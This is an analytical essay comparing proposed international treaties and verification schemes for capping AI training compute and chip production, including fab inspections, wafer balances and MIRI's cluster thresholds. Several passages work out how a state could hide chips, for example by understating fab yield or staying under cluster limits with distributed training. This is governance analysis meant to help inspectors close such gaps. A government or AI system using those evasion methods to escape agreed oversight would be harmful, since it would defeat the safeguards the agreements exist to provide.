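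In this draft, states only promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, which would verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A companion paper to the treaty, *Taking control* (2023), recommends that the United States and Britain adopt national caps first, and that the first country to do so draft the international treaty. It treats monitoring as feasible because only a few data centers are powerful enough for advanced AI development. This is probably why the treaty starts with data centers and leaves out the fabs.

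Miotti's text contains no penalties. States would settle disputes by negotiation and report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. A member could withdraw on six months' notice. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the cap in about 28 hours, so the notice period would barely slow a state that already had the chips.

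### Licences and a chip registry

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, then wrote a much longer plan with several colleagues. *A Narrow Path* has three phases. The first consists of national laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for 20 years, and the second sets up international institutions. Koopmanschap and Barten, who analyze the April 2025 edition, list a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times the cap in the 2023 treaty. They also list a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on processing speed, or about 10,000 H100s at Shavit's figure. If the speed limit applies to the training cluster, it is the stricter of the two, because a cluster at that limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

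ControlAI's brief for governments describes a licensing system below these bans, with three tiers of licence. The first is for developers who want to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, who would have to present a detailed plan for reducing the risks. Computing capacity would also require a licence starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are.

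For hardware, the plan relies on a registry of chip locations and on reports of how much computing power is in use. Koopmanschap and Barten do not list production tracking, factory inspections, a production cap or export controls among its measures. Its monitoring therefore begins after chips leave the factory, and it would miss a chip that never enters the registry, as would Shavit's random checks. To address this, the plan would use satellites, aircraft and electricity records to search for hidden data centers.

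The main sanctions in *A Narrow Path* are the power to refuse a licence and, in an emergency, an order to shut a model down. One reader of the plan's announcement objected that a cloud company might hesitate to shut down a customer's model because it would lose money, and suggested that the regulator control the shutdown instead. *A Narrow Path* also calls for national regulators that are independent enough of political decisions. That is a large assumption in China, where the regulator would answer to the government whose projects it was supposed to restrain.

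### Controls built into the chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a similar proposal in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), with the same 10²⁷ FLOP limit on training. Its speed limit, which applies to running a model, is ten times higher, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would report to a regulator once they passed 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first with quarterly estimates and later with figures that the chips certify.

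According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's proposal would track chip production as well as chip locations. Its main duty on manufacturers, however, concerns what they build into the chips. AI hardware companies that operate in the United States or do business with its government would have to meet a set of requirements on their chips and software. A cluster with fast connections and a capacity above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" and would stop computing without it. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, but several governments could share the role, in which case a chip would run only if enough of them signed the permission.

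Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause on training runs above the limit. The United States could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. A national licensing system would come within a year. The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the IAEA. Members would hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones, and the chips would report their use directly to the agency. Export controls would keep the best hardware from non-members.

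Aguirre's steps do not include factory inspections or limits on factory output. The agency would have to trust each government to make its own manufacturers install the controls properly, without the secret bypasses that Shavit had warned about. The penalties would fall mostly on companies. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm even without negligence, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

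### Quotas on chip production

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reaches further into chip manufacturing than the other proposals. Eight volunteers at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, wrote it. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten give the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, but the original paper mentions that figure only as an example of what regulators cite. It favors having an expert panel set the threshold and lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing power.

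Their controls start with the machines and materials that chip factories buy. An international body would keep a register of critical items in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing and design | EUV lithography machines, chip design software, inspection tools, specialized lenses and lasers |
| Components and consumables | Patterned masks for EUV, very pure gases, light-sensitive chemicals, quartz parts |
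| Advanced packaging | Machines that bond dies together, equipment for making HBM and for packaging methods such as CoWoS |

Suppliers would declare these items and tag them with barcodes or radio chips, and customs officers would check them at borders. The second tier would be hard to police because ordinary chip factories use large amounts of the same gases and chemicals. The first and third tiers are more useful for a treaty on AI chips, and few companies make the most important machines in them.

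Every factory that makes high-performance AI chips would also have to register and report how many it makes, their specifications and where they go. A working group would define these chips, and could do so by speed, memory or scores on MLPerf, a standard set of AI performance tests. Its suggested members would come from American and European agencies and the "Chip 4" countries (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). The list does not include China, which has the main rival supply chain.

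In addition to the register and the reports, the paper proposes production quotas, which governments would divide among their domestic manufacturers and adjust as risks and demand changed. It gives no number for the quotas and no formula for dividing them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the only other one with a production cap is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes an annual limit.

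To check the quotas, manufacturers would log every batch of wafers in a digital ledger that nobody could alter. National regulators, with support from international teams, would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records. The ledger would stop a factory from changing an old entry but not from making a false one, so the checks on output matter much more than the technology. The paper also calls for on-site inspections of fabs and surprise audits of production records, although Koopmanschap and Barten do not credit the plan with factory inspections.

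A manufacturer that broke its quota could lose its licence, pay fines, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. In serious cases, governments could close the factory or cut it off from world supply chains. These penalties are much heavier than those in the three earlier proposals, but the proposal does not specify who would impose them on a government that had ordered the quota violation.

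### What a production cap would achieve

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that fewer chips would leave less hardware for unmonitored training, and that a slower build-up would give regulators time to develop safety tests. The size of this effect depends on how fast the stock of chips would otherwise grow. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world's AI computing power would be 6.25 times today's after two years and nearly 16 times after three. If a treaty froze chip output at today's level, computing power would be about 2.8 times today's after two years and 3.7 times after three, which is less than half and about a quarter of what it would be without the freeze.

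Two years into a freeze, the smaller stock of chips would let Shavit's system catch a given training run with less than half as many random checks. A state that left the treaty would also have fewer chips to race with, though older, unregistered chips would matter for longer.

A cap on production could not replace a cap on training, however, because the chips that already exist are enough for many forbidden runs:

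| Proposal | Training ban above | Lighter rules start at | H100s needed to reach the ban in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 390 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | None given | 3,900 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 390,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 390,000 |

The last column uses Shavit's speed for the H100 and assumes that the chips never sit idle. The 390,000 chips for the largest run are about 1 percent of the 38 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2026. Even if all chip production stopped, existing chips would provide enough computing power for about a hundred such runs a month. The case for a production cap therefore depends on its effect over several years and on a monitoring system that already covers most existing chips.

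### The cost to ordinary users

The main drawback of a cap is that it also limits harmless uses. A chipmaker cannot know whether a chip will be used to train a forbidden model or forecast the weather, so a quota reduces the supply for both. Universities, hospitals and small companies would probably lose out, since the five largest chip owners can pay more.

Al Ramiah and colleagues answer that governments can set quotas to match legitimate demand, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) does each year for controlled medicines. The DEA can use prescriptions to help judge medical need, but nothing comparable exists for AI chips. Demand for chips also changes faster than demand for medicines. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year to meet demand, a quota based on last year's sales would meet only 40 percent of this year's demand. A quota large enough to avoid that shortage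 would do little to slow AI developers.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay about a different proposal called Plan A, defends chip regulation with the same comparison to medicines. Factories making drugs such as Adderall must register and accept inspections, as must the pharmacies that buy from them. The essay concedes that higher prices are a loss but considers this one of the more harmless examples. The argument is persuasive for registration and inspection, whose cost is mostly paperwork, but less so for a tight cap, because scarcity can raise chip prices by far more than the paperwork costs.

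Aguirre responds that the world would lose little by giving up the largest models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power of GPT-4, and people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Aguirre admits that slower progress on new cures would be a real loss but thinks it is worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe. This argument supports limits on training, but it also gives a reason not to cap chip production, because Aguirre expects the smaller models to keep needing huge numbers of specialized chips. A government could accept the whole essay and still let factories make as many registered chips as they could sell.

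### The incentive to cheat

A cap that made chips scarce would make them worth more to smugglers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market in chips is already growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of rules, including limits on the computing power used for training. Its evidence comes from American export controls, which Chinese buyers never agreed to. A treaty that included China might remove some of the demand for smuggled chips by letting Chinese companies buy them legally, but a tight quota would create new demand in every member country.

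Al Ramiah and colleagues reject voluntary agreements for frontier AI because the economic and political rewards for breaking them are too great. They cite research suggesting that such rewards are why the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control agreement among 42 countries, had no noticeable effect on weapon sales. They propose a binding treaty with inspections, backed by the threat of losing essential suppliers. This threat would be very effective against a Taiwanese or South Korean factory that depends on ASML's machines, but much weaker against China, whose factories already work without EUV lithography. Governments could instead offer China access to ASML's machines as a reward for joining, but that would help it make more chips.

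Dividing the quotas might be harder than enforcing them. The paper's models include OPEC, whose members have often pumped more oil than they agreed to. If quotas followed current output, China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, because Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Equal quotas would either force deep cuts in the production of American-designed chips or let Chinese output grow many times over. It would be hard to get both Washington and Beijing to accept either arrangement.

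Because governments would assign quotas to domestic manufacturers, most of Nvidia's and Google's chips, which are made in Taiwan, would count against Taiwan's quota and not the American one. But Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and it could not easily join a treaty like Miotti's, which is open to states and names the UN Secretary-General as depositary. IAEA inspectors do visit Taiwanese reactors despite Taiwan's status, under an arrangement that includes the United States.

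Aguirre thinks leaders would be less tempted to cheat if they understood that nobody could control a superintelligence, since winning the race would then give them no advantage. Washington and Beijing would each have to reach that conclusion independently before a treaty could work. But AI chips are also valuable for business, science and weapons, so a government that sincerely feared superintelligence might still want more chips than its quota allowed. A production cap would therefore need inspectors who could check a factory's output without relying on the word of its owner or its government. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe such inspections only in outline.

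## Watching the factories: four verification studies, 2024 to 2025

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 supply much of the detail that Al Ramiah and colleagues leave out of their factory inspections. The studies examine how one government could check that another is keeping whatever rules the two have agreed on, but none contains a draft treaty. They focus mostly on data centers, so their advice on factories is scattered and often brief.

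*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data center, including inspecting fabs. Lead author Akash Wasil had helped Miotti draft the compute-cap treaty of 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, estimates how feasible a long list of measures would be. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, set out six separate systems for catching violations. Lead author Mauricio Baker also wrote the 2023 inspection plan. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), led by Oxford researchers, examines which kinds of AI agreement governments could verify at all. Its 27 authors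 include Scher and one of Baker's co-authors. Because of these overlaps, agreement among the four studies should not be counted as four independent opinions.

### Why inspect the factory

Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions will hold if things go badly. One is that developers will be able to train a large model across many distant data centers with almost no loss of efficiency. A treaty would then have to cover small data centers too. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that a cheating government could split its chips among smaller sites. They recommend tracking chips from manufacture onwards, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones.

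Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of even one part of the AI value chain, from making chips to using finished models, can be useful. The fab is an obvious candidate, since every new chip starts there. Their main scheme concerns data centers. Governments would install special monitoring devices in them and run confidential checks in a separate data center that both sides had vetted. They judge that governments cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Fab inspection needs none of this equipment and could start sooner, but it would show only how many chips exist, not how they are used.

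The studies differ on what fab inspectors should check. Wasil and colleagues think inspections would be most useful for checking that new chips carry whatever built-in features a treaty requires. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors confirm that the plant has the capacity it claims and is not making or distributing chips without authorization. A production cap would depend on those two additional checks.

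### An inspector's route through a fab

Wasil and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors tour the chemical plant, draw up a detailed plan, examine the site and then review its records. They base the length and intensity of the visit on how dangerous the chemicals are. An inspection of a chip fab would naturally start with the plant's declared capacity.

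To check that figure, Wasil and colleagues would calculate the fab's maximum output from its floor area or, much as Baker proposed in 2023, from its number of lithography machines. Suppose one machine can print 60,000 wafer layers a month and each AI wafer needs 15 of them. Each machine can then handle 4,000 wafers a month, and a fab with three machines can handle 12,000. If the fab declares 10,000, inspectors know that the figure is possible, but not whether the fab also made the other 2,000 wafers, which could carry 126,000 large dies. Honest fabs also run below their limit, since machines break down and orders fluctuate. The calculation will therefore catch a fab that declares only half its output, but not one that leaves out a tenth.

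EUV machines help inspectors identify plants that can make the most advanced chips. But a plant without them may still make AI chips, since SMIC makes Huawei's with older machines that are common in ordinary fabs. Inspectors in China would have more machines to count and would find it harder to tell which of them work on AI chips.

Inspectors can next check wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month, by comparing the fab's log with its purchases of blank wafers and with the counters on its machines. These numbers will never match exactly, because fabs also run wafers just to test the equipment.

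Inspectors also have to know what is on the wafers, since a manager could label a batch of AI wafers as phone wafers. The difference is visible because a wafer of Nvidia H100s holds about 63 dies, while a wafer of 100-square-millimeter phone processors holds about 640. Wasil and colleagues propose examining a sample of chips midway through production to check for the required features, which would also expose a mislabeled batch.

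Chips designed only to run finished models are a harder case. According to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study, the market for them has grown since 2024, and a determined government might be able to train models on them, though inefficiently. A treaty would have to specify whether inspectors count them.

A wafer takes roughly 16 weeks to become shipped chips, so a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 37,000 between start and shipment at any moment. Inspectors have to count these wafers, and Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in their fab inspections. Inspectors also have to compare each shipment with the wafers started about four months earlier. If a fab raises its wafer starts by 5 percent a month and inspectors compare starts and shipments from the same month, about a sixth of the chips will seem to be missing even if none are.

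The fab scraps wafers that break or fail during processing. Tests on the remaining wafers measure the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Yield is the hardest figure for outsiders to check.

When chips ship, the fab's records have to link to those of other firms in the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would have each firm document every transfer and every period of storage. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the fab inspection to register new chips for location tracking, if the chips support it, so that tracking begins before they leave.

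### One month's wafer balance

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors combine figures like these into a balance. Each plant sends the IAEA an itemized list of the type, quantity, form and location of its nuclear material, along with any changes since the last list. The agency compares the list with its inspectors' measurements to check whether anything is missing. Krawec suggests similar lists for the hardware in data centers. The method fits a fab at least as well, because the wafers going in and the dies coming out can both be counted.

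The logic die of the H100 measures 814 square millimeters. Engineers often estimate the number of whole dies on a 300-millimeter wafer, N, with the formula

N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 86.8. The subtracted term, 23.4, allows for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 63.

Chipmakers keep their yields confidential, so the 70 percent yield in this example is an assumption, as are the 10,000 wafer starts and the 200 scrapped wafers. The table compares an honest declaration with one that understates the yield by five percentage points.

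| | Honest declaration | False declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafers scrapped | 200 | 200 |
| Dies tested | 617,400 | 617,400 |
| Yield | 70 percent | 65 percent |
| Working dies | 432,180 | 401,310 |
| Rejected dies | 185,220 | 216,090 |

The false declaration hides 30,870 working dies a month. That is five percentage points of 617,400 dies, whether the true yield is 70 percent or 50 percent. In a year, the fab could hide about 370,000 dies. Once packaged with memory and running at Shavit's speed for the H100, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* would ban training, in about a month.

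A five-point discrepancy is believable. Yields usually rise as engineers refine a process and fall when something goes wrong. They also depend on what the customer accepts. Nvidia designed the H100 die with 144 processing blocks but sells the chip with at most 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks still passes. A die that fails this standard might be good enough for a cheaper version with fewer blocks. A fab could honestly report two quite different yields for the same wafers, so a treaty would need its own definition of a working die.

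The fab can hide about 4,400 working dies by falsely reporting another 100 scrapped wafers, compared with nearly 6,200 by understating its yield by one percentage point.

Inspectors could close most of this gap by controlling the rejected dies. Under the false declaration, the plant should have 216,090 of them. If the managers have removed the good ones, a count would find the pile 30,870 short. If the good dies are still in the pile, one in seven supposed rejects works, and an inspector who retests 30 at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Honest tests also fail some good dies, so inspectors would look for a rate of working rejects well above normal. This requires a rule against destroying rejected dies before inspectors have counted and sampled them. The fab could still top up the pile with bad dies from undeclared wafers, but it would then have to hide those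 wafers too.

The hidden dies would also need memory. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 30,870 a month would need about 2.5 million gigabytes. Inspectors would also check the HBM makers in South Korea and the United States, so a false yield report in Taiwan would need a matching false report in another country. This cross-check is weaker in China because one government has authority over the logic fabs, memory makers and packaging plants, and because many of Huawei's chips probably don't use HBM.

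Both 2024 studies include continuous monitoring of fabs. The most useful places for permanent inspectors and cameras are probably the testing floor and the scrap store. Watching the gates would not help much, because a month's worth of hidden dies would weigh about 45 kilograms and fit in a small van.

### Ruling out hidden chips

Even an accurate balance covers only the fabs that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden chips as one of several problems a verifier has to solve, separate from false reports about what declared chips are doing. They are concerned with violations that take thousands of high-end chips several months. Each of their six layers is a set of methods that could in principle verify a whole agreement alone, so each includes some way to deal with hidden chips.

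| Layer | How it would deal with hidden chips | Does it depend on finding the factories? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Chips refuse to do forbidden work, wherever they are | Yes, since every fab has to build the features in |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Random checks of who holds each chip, from manufacture to destruction | Yes, since the checks start from a list of chips made |
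| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Sealed server cases that disable chips doing forbidden work | Largely, since someone has to fit a case to every server |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report hidden chips or plants | No |
| Interviews with staff | Employees give hidden chips away by accident | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies find them with spies, intercepted messages or hacking | No |

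The custody checks and the sealed cases could swap layers, since neither depends on the devices in its own layer. Baker and colleagues rate inspections of suspected secret data centers as only a supplement to the six layers, because a state could build a site underground or underwater. Custody checks would still work if the state had scattered its chips over many small sites.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but the three technical layers are much less independent for hidden chips, because all three rely on someone having found the factories. Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that locked chips help only after governments have tracked down the fabs, and perhaps the older computing clusters. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a hidden stock of chips, six independent layers would catch it 98 percent of the time. If a secret fab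 defeats all three technical layers at once, the chance falls to 88 percent, and detection depends entirely on people talking or on spies.

Scher and Thiergart, like Koopmanschap and Barten, think that a secret fab would be very hard to build, and that tracking EUV machines and other critical components could probably prevent one for years. They would also track the hundreds to thousands of specialists without whom a country would struggle to build an advanced fab. They worry most that highly capable AI systems could help a state find another way to make chips.

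Secret overproduction at a known fab is more plausible, and the evidence from staff is mixed. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in chip manufacturing about changes to the mask that carries a chip's design. Many people would normally know of a change, because the software requires approvals, several managers sign off and engineers test the new chips for anomalies. These checks make it hard to secretly add a bypass to a chip's design, but they do little to stop a fab from printing extra wafers with a mask it already has. Falsifying a yield report might take only a few people in the testing department.

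Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs with rewards, anonymous reporting and regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers, to make it harder for a state to silence anyone. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well such programs would work, since a careful violator would involve only a small group of loyal and closely watched staff.

### How certain a verifier must be

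Harack and colleagues count the burden of proving negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. For example, no number of inspections can completely establish that a country has no hidden chips. Baker and colleagues accept this and mention that a verifier might consider 90 percent confidence sufficient. In 2023, Shavit chose the same figure for random chip checks.

The required chance of detection has to hold for the weakest check in the system, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a government that decides to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 99 percent of forbidden training runs on declared chips but only 40 percent of hidden stocks, a well-informed cheater faces a 40 percent risk of being caught. Spending more on counting rejected dies might raise that risk, but spending more on auditing data centers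 would not.

Scher and Thiergart use a different standard. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, and they want verification and enforcement to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A country that could openly use three million H100s would need about 97 times as long for the same run if it had only one month's hidden dies from the example fab, which nearly meets the target. With a year's hidden dies, it would need only eight times as long. A small leak that continues for a long time is therefore worse than it looks in any one month's balance, so inspectors should add up the discrepancies over several years.

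A persistent discrepancy would still not prove that anyone had cheated. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate the problem, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary halt to some computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. For a fab with a suspicious yield, more intrusive checks might mean permanently stationing inspectors on the testing floor.

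### How soon inspections could begin

Scher and Thiergart give each measure a feasibility rating and an estimate of the time needed to design and introduce it. These are the ratings for chip production:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of the main production facilities | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, with inventory audits | High | Under 1 year |
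| Intelligence work to find unregistered plants | High | Under 1 year |
| Export controls shared by all members | High | Under 2 years |
| Chain of custody through the supply chain | Medium | 1 to 3 years |
| Tracking raw materials, components and machines | Medium | 1 to 3 years |

"High" means that the authors know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that some new technology is needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. Paperwork on chip shipments scores lower than putting foreign inspectors in a fab, probably because chain of custody involves many firms in several countries and there are few advanced fabs.

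In their ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A "high" rating for fab inspection therefore means that inspectors would know how to do the job once Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and China had let them in, and doesn't measure the chance that those governments would.

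The other studies suggest that even the technical part needs more work. Wasil and colleagues say that the expertise for fab inspections exists but that governments still have to decide what standards inspectors should apply. Because chip-making is so complex, they warn, inspectors without highly specialized knowledge may miss violations. They recommend exercises in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it. Nobody has published such an exercise for a fab's yield records, which would be an inexpensive place to start. Krawec rates the feasibility of itemized hardware lists as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

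Shared export controls would reduce the number of governments that have to cooperate. Members would agree on a list of countries that could buy AI chips and major components only with a license from an international authority. Scher and Thiergart warn that such an agreement would be hard to protect if a member later decided to break it.

### Trade secrets

Fab owners would object most strongly to exposing their secrets. A fab's value lies largely in how its engineers set up hundreds of processing steps, and its customers trust it with their unreleased designs. Its yields and order volumes are also valuable to competitors. Wasil and colleagues list the threat to intellectual property among the main limitations of fab inspections. The need for expert inspectors increases this threat, because many people who understand an advanced fab have worked for one of its rivals.

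Wasil and colleagues reply that inspectors can have enough access to confirm that nobody is breaking the rules without seeing everything. For the wafer balance, an inspector needs to count wafers, dies and rejects but does not need to see the machines' settings. Most of the counting can happen at the entrance, on the testing floor and in the scrap store, so a fab could cover much of its other equipment.

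The yield is harder to protect, because anyone who knows how many dies passed and how many failed can calculate it. Baker and colleagues describe a method that might help, although they designed it for AI models. The inspected side feeds its data into a computer that both sides have vetted, and the computer outputs only a short result, such as pass or fail. At a fab, the computer would take the counts and report whether the balance is within the agreed tolerance. Foreign governments would then learn nothing about the yield, but the inspectors who counted the rejects could still learn it, so secrecy would also depend on their discretion. Nuclear plants already rely on similar discretion from the IAEA, which, as Krawec notes, keeps their declarations confidential.

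Checking a chip's design is much more intrusive than counting chips. If a treaty requires built-in controls, somebody must confirm that the chips contain them and have no secret bypass. Scher and Thiergart propose that a small group of experts from each country examine the designs under strong information security and then compare them with a few finished chips chosen at random. Baker and colleagues explain that technicians could strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and check that the circuits match the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by stripping a separate copy of the chip down to each layer.

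To limit what such an examination reveals, the technicians could scan only the part of the chip that handles security. Baker and colleagues also suggest that disclosure may harm companies less than it appears, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs. This probably wouldn't reassure Nvidia, because a rival that has stolen the last generation of chips still wants the next one, and inspectors would have to see new designs before the chips went on sale.

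Baker and colleagues expect states to trust an international body's inspectors more readily than a rival's officials, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The same arrangement might work for fab visits. Refusing access on grounds of secrecy should also have consequences. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

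None of these methods would hide how many AI chips SMIC makes, which may be the number China most wants to keep secret. Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's output and yield. Washington could see from an honest declaration how well its export controls are working and where to tighten them. Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for cases like this, where a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance will make it less secure. Limited access and sealed computers can protect recipes and designs, but a treaty on chip production has to reveal how many chips each country makes. China would have little reason to disclose its output unless the other members promised not to use the figure against SMIC, or relaxed the export controls in return.

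## The MIRI draft agreement: the chips and factories it covers

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed draft so far. Scher, who wrote the 2024 verification study with Thiergart, wrote it with Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta. A treaty that made China reveal how many AI chips it produces would have to offer China something in return, and this draft offers the right to buy foreign chips. Members could sell AI chips to each other fairly freely, as long as a treaty body could track each chip from the factory to a declared data center.

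The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which its drafters think could take decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in Miotti's treaty, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of existing models (post-training) would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The agreement also closes the gap in Miotti's definition of a FLOP. It counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot escape the cap by using numbers with fewer bits.

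In a conference paper of the same title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) judge that the plan would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They add that the political will does not yet exist.

### Article II: the hardware under the rules

Article II contains the definitions on which the rules for chips and factories depend:

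| Term | Definition | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computer chip | Any chip made with a 28-nanometer process or a finer one | Nothing |
| AI chip | An advanced chip designed mainly for AI computing, including GPUs and TPUs, and possibly other hardware that owners can adapt for AI | The precise definition |
| AI chip manufacturing equipment | Machines that fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips | The full list of machines |
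| Covered chip cluster | A set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory | How close together the chips must be |

The 28-nanometer threshold covers ordinary processors for phones, televisions and many cars. This matters only for exports, because the agreement restricts sales of these chips to non-members but not trade in them between members.

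The definition of an AI chip is harder to apply. It lists GPUs without exception, although companies design many GPUs for video games. The examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", but Japan's Fugaku runs on general-purpose processors and has no GPUs. The draft leaves such cases to an annex that nobody has written.

The draft agreement applies its main rules to clusters so that they don't depend on that annex. A group of chips counts as a cluster if the chips are in the same place, the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or the chips work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the capacity threshold, so the rules don't cover them, but adding a third server in the same building brings all three under the rules.

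For other chips, the draft agreement uses combined total processing performance (TPP), which puts the threshold at about 253,000. It takes 32 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to cross it, but only five of Nvidia's B300s.

The November 2025 text counted only computing capacity, and the memory limit was added later. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a MIRI researcher points out that a cheater could collect thousands of chips in groups just under the computing limit and train one model across all of them. The agreement already banned this, but inspectors who found one small group would struggle to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme.

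The memory limit also settles some disputes over how to measure computing speed. At 8-bit speed, a B300 equals only 2.5 H100s, so a cluster of six would stay below the computing-capacity threshold. Its 1,728 gigabytes of memory would still bring it under the rules.

Under Article II, a set of AI chips in one place is a covered cluster if it has more capacity than 16 H100s, whether or not anyone has switched the chips on. A crate of 17 H100s in a warehouse would qualify. Read literally, this makes every busy packaging plant, server factory and distributor the holder of a covered cluster, with all the duties of a data center. The rules for new chips are probably meant to apply instead until the chips are installed, but the text should make this explicit.

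### Why the line is at 16 chips

MIRI wanted a threshold that no hobbyist would cross by accident. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching 16 would take roughly 48 to 160 home computers.

The line also has to be low enough to make a forbidden run impractical. At full speed an H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the authors assume that training achieves half of this. The time in seconds that 16 chips need for a run of F operations is therefore

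t = F / (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = F / (1.58 × 10¹⁶)

Without declaring any chips, an owner could reach 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, would take a hundred times longer, or two years.

By the same formula, an owner who breaks the rules could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days with sixteen H100s, a cluster that nobody has to declare. Newer chips also shorten the two years needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Four B300s stay under both the capacity line and the memory limit, and at half speed on 4-bit numbers they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 months. The 14-month figure overstates the threat, because training on 4-bit numbers is difficult and a 4-bit operation accomplishes less than an 8-bit one.

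Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to match Grok 4's training run, so the limit could seem far too strict. The drafters deliberately set the ban 500 times below that run to leave a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms improve, the treaty body could lower the limit, perhaps to eight H100s. In a footnote to the earlier version on *If Anyone Builds It*, the drafters describe 16 as twice the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book.

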